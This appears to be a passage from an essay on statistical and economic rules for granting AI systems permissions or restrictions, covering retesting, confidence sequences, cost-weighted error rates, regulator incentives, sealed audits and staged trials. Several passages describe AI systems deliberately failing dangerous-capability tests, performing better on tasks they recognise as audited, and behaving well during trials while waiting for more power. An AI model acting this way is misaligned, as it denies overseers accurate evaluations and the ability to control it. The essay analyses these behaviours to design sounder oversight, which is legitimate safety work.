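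Retesting is much less safe when a developer can keep trying and report only the best result. If each try has a 5% chance of a lucky pass, ten independent tries give a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of at least one, and 27 tries give a 75% chance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, before it released Llama 4. Some developers could withdraw the scores they didn't like. The Arena ranks models and has no pass mark, but a permission test run the same way would be easy to pass by luck. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for the rival developer Cohere, recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting private variants to, for example, three at a time.

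The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls retesting until a product passes "testing into compliance". Under the guidance, laboratories should set the maximum number of retests in advance and report every result, including failures. They should also avoid averaging a failed result with later ones, since the average can hide a bad batch. AI evaluators, however, are trying to measure an average, so they can safely combine results if the new questions are drawn at random from the same pool and the system hasn't changed.

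They can't pool results from different versions of a system, so a developer that revises its system and reapplies needs a new test each time. Someone also has to decide how much risk of error to allow across the whole series. deVadoss simulated 24 applications in a row, with 400 tasks in each test. About 70% of the versions were acceptable, and the rest had failure rates exactly at the permitted limit.

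| Error rate allowed at each attempt | Acceptable versions certified | Series with at least one false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Halved every time | 21% | 1% |
| Reset to 5% every time | 94% | 23% |
| Drawn from a budget that each certificate tops up | 92% | 34% |

The topped-up budget is a method called alpha-investing. It roughly controls the share of certificates that are false, so the number of false certificates can grow with the number of true ones. In the simulation, that share was under 3%. The method seems reasonable for routine permissions. Halving is safer for clearing systems of danger, where one mistake could be disastrous, but it would leave many harmless systems restricted.

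### Stopping when the answer is clear

Ideally, evaluators would keep asking questions until the answer was clear. But the error rate of an ordinary confidence bound holds only if they fix the number of questions in advance. If they check the running total after each of ten equal batches and stop as soon as the system passes, a system exactly at the threshold passes about 17% of the time, and if they keep checking indefinitely, it eventually passes.

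A confidence sequence solves this problem. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of confidence intervals that stay valid no matter how long sampling continues. At 95% confidence, the chance that any interval in the series ever misses the true value is at most 5%. Evaluators can therefore check the interval after every question and stop whenever they like.

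*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple way to build one, which divides the total permitted error, δ, among all the possible stopping points:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

margin = √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ).

The shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. Evaluators can grant the permission as soon as L reaches T_C, or lift the restriction as soon as U falls below T_D.

Checking results early requires a wider margin. With a total error of 10%, or 5% on each side, this formula gives a margin of 9.3 points after 1,000 questions, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary bound. Closing the dead zone in the running example would take about 4,000 questions instead of 268. Better methods widen the margin much less. A sequence tuned for the planned length of the test can have a margin of about 2.8 standard errors at that length, and would close the dead zone with about 760 questions. The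 test can also end early in easy cases. With the same sequence, a system scoring 75 would get the permission after about 50 questions.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, try to use even fewer questions by choosing the most informative ones based on earlier models' results. Picking questions at random sometimes worked just as well. Their intervals also describe a model's average on a fixed set of questions, so they would overstate how much evaluators know about its performance on future tasks.

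Sequential testing can't shrink the permanent part of the dead zone, and testing a system very close to a threshold could continue almost indefinitely. Evaluators need to set a maximum test length, after which they accept the result they have. They should also hide the running score from the system so that it can't adjust its performance to reach a target score.

### Setting confidence levels from costs

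Nothing about the rule requires 95% confidence. Suppose that wrongly granting a permission costs W, wrongly refusing it costs R, and the chance that the system is incompetent is p. Granting the permission has an expected cost of pW, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Granting is cheaper when

p < R / (R + W).

If a wrongful permission is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the limit is 1/20, or 5%. If it is only four times as bad, the limit is 20%, and margin b shrinks from 1.645 standard errors to 0.84. On a 100-question test, this narrows the dead zone from 6.4 points to 2.4.

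The same calculation can widen the zone. If missing a dangerous system is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, evaluators should restrict a system unless the chance that it is dangerous is below 1%. Margin a then rises to 11.6 points, and the dead zone is 5.8 points wide even with the relaxed permission.

The calculation assumes that a 95% bound leaves a 5% chance that the system is incompetent, which is right only if evaluators had no particular expectation before the test. If they expected systems of this kind to average 55, with a standard deviation of 5, a score of 56.6 on a 100-question test is enough to bring that chance down to 5%, but if they expected an average of 45, the system needs a score of 66.6. A developer and a regulator could easily differ by 10 points in the average they expect.

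### Weighing everything together

Economists have a more basic objection to fixed confidence levels. Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, argues that a decision rule should consider how serious each error is as well as how often it happens. In Manski's example, patients with a usually fatal cancer live for one year on the standard treatment. A new treatment gives them either four months or five years. A conventional trial allows a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

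Regret is the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it causes. Wrongly adopting the treatment loses eight months of life, for a regret of 1/30 of a year, while wrongly rejecting it loses four years, for a regret of 4/5 of a year. Swapping the two error rates would cut the larger regret to 1/5 of a year.

Applied to the two-bound rule, the objection is that someone trying to minimise expected loss would weigh both errors and the losses from the dead zone together. Suppose a system scores 55 on the 100-question test. If evaluators had no prior expectation, there is a 16% chance that its true score is below 50 and the same chance that it is above 60. Suppose also that a wrongful permission or a missed danger counts as a loss of 19, and a needless refusal or restriction as a loss of 1.

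| Decision | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Restrict, no permission | 1.7 |
| Restrict, with permission | 3.9 |
| No restriction, no permission | 3.9 |
| No restriction, with permission | 6.0 |

The dead-zone treatment has the lowest loss here. When losses are additive, choosing each bound from its own losses gives the same answer as weighing all the losses together, so the objection doesn't apply to bounds chosen this way.

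Using two separate bounds leaves out any interaction between the losses. If a system that is both restricted and untrusted is useless, and losing it altogether adds a further loss of 3, the dead-zone treatment leads to a greater loss than either of the middle options. A restriction might also limit the damage that an incompetent agent can do, which would reduce the loss from granting the permission.

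Regulators may also underestimate the losses from the dead zone if they count only accidents. deVadoss simulated a system whose failure rate jumped to 20% partway through its use. Handing the work back to a more reliable but more expensive alternative, such as human staff, cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But when each failure counted as a loss of 1 and each task handled by the alternative as a loss of 0.20, the total loss rose from 220 to 229.

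One reply to the expected-loss objection is that it needs a trusted prior, and the example with expectations of 45 and 55 shows how much depends on that prior. Manski's preferred rule doesn't need one. It minimises the largest regret that could occur at any true level of capability. Suppose the harm from a wrongful permission grows with the system's distance below the threshold, and is 19 times as large per point as the loss from a wrongful refusal. The margin that minimises the largest regret is then only about 1.08 standard errors, because the systems most often misjudged are close to the threshold, where mistakes matter least. Doing the same for danger would cut the dead zone on the 100-question test from 6.4 points to 0.8. If danger rises suddenly at the threshold instead of gradually, this reduction disappears.

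*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) defends conventional tests partly by pointing to well-documented weaknesses in expected utility theory. This defence is weak because the best-known evidence of those weaknesses concerns how people actually choose, and a regulator could still aim to minimise losses.

### Applicants who know more than the regulator

A better reply is that developers choose whether to apply. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of a company that knows its drug is useless. A trial costs $10 million and gives the drug a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to make $40 million, so it will apply.

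A regulator can therefore deter bad applicants with a fixed error rate, without anyone agreeing on a prior. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, shows that the regulator can screen them all out by setting the rate equal to the cost of the trial divided by the benefit of approval. For an average Phase III drug trial, the last stage before approval, this ratio is around 15%. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, recommend setting the rate strictly below that ratio.

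This is a good argument for fixing an error rate, but not for setting it at 5%. If an AI test costs the developer $1 million and the permission is worth $100 million, the rate has to be below 1%, which widens the dead zone. Making the developer pay more to apply would allow a higher rate. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, combine the two approaches by anticipating who will apply and choosing a threshold that balances both kinds of error.

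All these models assume that applicants know their own quality but can't choose their test results. This is reasonable for a well-audited competence test, but not for a test of dangerous capabilities that a system can fail on purpose. The system can appear harmless every time, so no error rate would deter it. Expected-loss calculations fail for the same reason, unless someone can say how often systems hide their ability and how much they hide.

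### Point estimates from precise tests

Another option is to drop the margins and act on the score, if the test is precise. OIML calls this "simple acceptance" or "shared risk". Under its scheme for checking instruments, described earlier, a ten-point gap allows a standard error of at most 0.83 points.

With a test that precise, only systems very close to a threshold are at much risk of the wrong decision. A system at 61 goes unrestricted about 12% of the time, and one at 62 less than 1%.

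In trade, the manufacturer and the customer agree to share that risk. A customer can make a similar agreement with an AI developer about a system's competence. But the people a dangerous system might harm have made no such agreement, so simple acceptance is much harder to defend when deciding whether to restrict a system.

It also brings back the full ten-point target for gaming, and a precise test lets a system hit that target more reliably. The cap doesn't help, because it applies to sampling noise, not hidden ability. OIML mentions a related method, common in electrical laboratories, in which the laboratory tightly controls its instruments and test conditions and then treats the uncertainty as negligible. AI evaluators could fix the prompt and tools in the same way, but this would only make the score more repeatable, and a better prompt might still bring out much more ability.

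One compromise is to use the point estimate for the permission and keep the upper bound for the restriction. The dead zone is then a − G points wide. With an elicitation allowance of 8 and a standard error of 0.83, a is about 9.4 points, so a ten-point gap leaves no dead zone. This raises the customer's risk of relying on an incompetent system but leaves the public's protection unchanged.

### Smaller permissions

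Both thresholds depend on what the system will be allowed to do. Letting an agent merge code unattended might require a capability of 50, while letting it edit files that a person will review might require only 40. For the smaller permission, the threshold gap is 20 points, and the 100-question test has a clear band of 3.6 points instead of a dead zone. An agent that scores 55 on that test would still be restricted, but it could do useful work.

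Manski (2026) argues more generally in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision-makers can act sensibly without accepting one hypothesis and rejecting the others, even though some uncertainty would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. This favours such compromises, because evaluators needn't decide whether an agent is "competent" before they give it anything to do.

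Several proposals divide autonomy this way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permissions for routine, easily reversed tasks and vary permissions with the risk for high-stakes ones. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) starts with people reviewing every output, then lets the AI act directly, under supervision, in narrowly defined cases. *Soei* requires every claim about an agent's work to be verified or explicitly flagged if the agent edits files without step-by-step approval.

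Restrictions can be narrow too, as they were for Claude Opus 4. Blocking only a few dangerous requests doesn't shrink the dead zone, but a system in the zone loses fewer uses. With all such divisions, a user or an agent can split a forbidden task into permitted pieces. A developer that applies for many small permissions also has many chances to pass by luck.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to grant rewards gradually without attracting unfit applicants. Its contracts track evidence with an e-process, a running score that an unfit applicant has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever raising to 10, at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever raising to 20, and so on. Suppose it costs $1 million to apply. A regulator could grant a permission worth $5 million at a score of 10 and another worth $10 million at 20. An unfit applicant can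 expect at most $0.5 million from each, or $1 million in total, so it can't expect to profit no matter when it stops. The guarantee requires honest data and a reasonable estimate of what each permission is worth.

### What a trial can show

Granting permission as a limited, reversible trial can also produce evidence. Results on real tasks show how well an agent does the job, which reduces the part of the reliability discount that covers the gap between tests and real work. They also enlarge the sample, which reduces noise.

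Audit results are less reliable when the system knows which tasks people will check. deVadoss considers a system that fails 6% of the time when the limit is 5%. Auditors check 400 tasks, and the system fails 60% less often on any task it recognises as part of the audit. If it recognises all of them, it wrongly gets a certificate 74% of the time. If it recognises half, the figure is 9%. If auditors secretly choose the tasks from its ordinary work, as described earlier, the figure is 0.2%.

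Before the work starts, the auditors publish a cryptographic commitment to the sample they will check, which keeps the sample hidden until they reveal it when the work is finished. This proves that they didn't pick the sample afterwards. The method works only if the auditors can still tell a good result from a bad one at that point, and if the system can't detect the checking.

Even a sealed audit reveals little about a system that behaves well throughout the trial because it is waiting for more power. Such a system can pass without knowing which tasks people will check, as long as it can tell that it is still on trial, which the limits on its permissions may make obvious. A clean record shows that the system can do the work and chose to do it under those conditions, but not what it would do with wider access, so each increase in autonomy needs fresh monitoring and a way to reverse the system's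 actions.

A trial without incidents also doesn't justify lowering the upper bound, because an agent that never attacks a server during six months of bookkeeping may still know how to attack one.

### Who pays for imprecision

Under the two-bound rule, a wide interval hurts the developer on both decisions, so the developer has a reason to pay for longer and better tests. This is an advantage over rules that give developers the benefit of the doubt. At the earlier figure of about $3,900 per item for expert-labelled contracts, going from 100 questions to 619 would cost about $2 million. A leading developer might gladly pay that to get a product out of the dead zone, but a small one might not be able to.

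The developer has much less reason to pay for good elicitation than for extra test questions, because extra questions narrow its interval, while better elicitation may raise the upper bound and trigger a restriction. The developer also gains from choosing tests that favor it, such as easy tasks when competence is being measured and unsuitable tools when danger is. A regulator that leaves the testing budget to the developer should therefore expect precise results from tests that suit the developer.

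deVadoss suggests dividing up the work. The company deploying the system declares what mix of tasks it will handle, and an independent adjudicator draws the secret sample and judges the results. The regulator sets a total error budget for the whole company, so that the company can't get a new budget by splitting one deployment into several. The company decides how to spend the budget, and pays for the extra sampling when small groups of users need their own guarantee. Cloud platforms, app stores and insurers could demand the resulting record before they do business with it.

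An obvious way for companies to cheat is to misreport the declared mix. In 500 simulated deployments with eight kinds of task, companies that faced no penalty told the truth only 2% of the time, and exaggerating the share of easy work got unacceptable systems certified 46% of the time. The proposed remedy is a penalty that grows with the difference between the declared mix and the real one. When the penalty's weight was ten times the value of a certificate, false certification fell to 0.2%. Companies could still gain from some slight exaggerations, because the penalty for them is tiny.

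This remedy works better for measuring competence than for measuring danger. Ordinary traffic shows what customers ask for, but an attacker may choose a task that almost never appears in it, so someone other than the developer has to choose the tests for dangerous capabilities.

That person needs independence and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends independent auditors who disclose financial ties, limit the other services they sell to the companies they audit, and wait before moving between jobs at the auditor and the client. It notes that many experts hold shares in leading AI companies. Developers also decide who may examine their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, and researchers who probe too hard risk losing access. A regulator could collect the testing fee from the developer and assign the auditor itself. The developer would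 still bear the consequences of imprecise estimates, but it couldn't choose a lenient tester.

The elicitation allowance is the hardest term in the formula to reduce. None of these remedies legitimately reduces it, and evaluators still have to train copies of the system and run stress tests.

| Remedy | Standard error, s | Elicitation allowance | Reliability discount | Threshold gap, G | Main drawback |
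|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further testing | Falls, but repeated looks need wider margins | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Expensive near a threshold; unsafe if developers can hide failures |
| Lower confidence levels | Unchanged, but margins use fewer standard errors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | More wrong decisions near the thresholds |
| Point estimate with a cap | Capped, then ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Unchanged | Restores the full target for two-sided gaming |
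| Smaller permissions | Unchanged | Unchanged | May fall if people check the work | Rises as T_C falls | Less autonomy; users can split up forbidden tasks |
| Reversible trial | Falls as real tasks accumulate | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged | A patient system can wait until the trial ends |
| Developer pays for tests | Falls | May be set too low | May be set too low | Unchanged | Flattering tests; hard on small developers |
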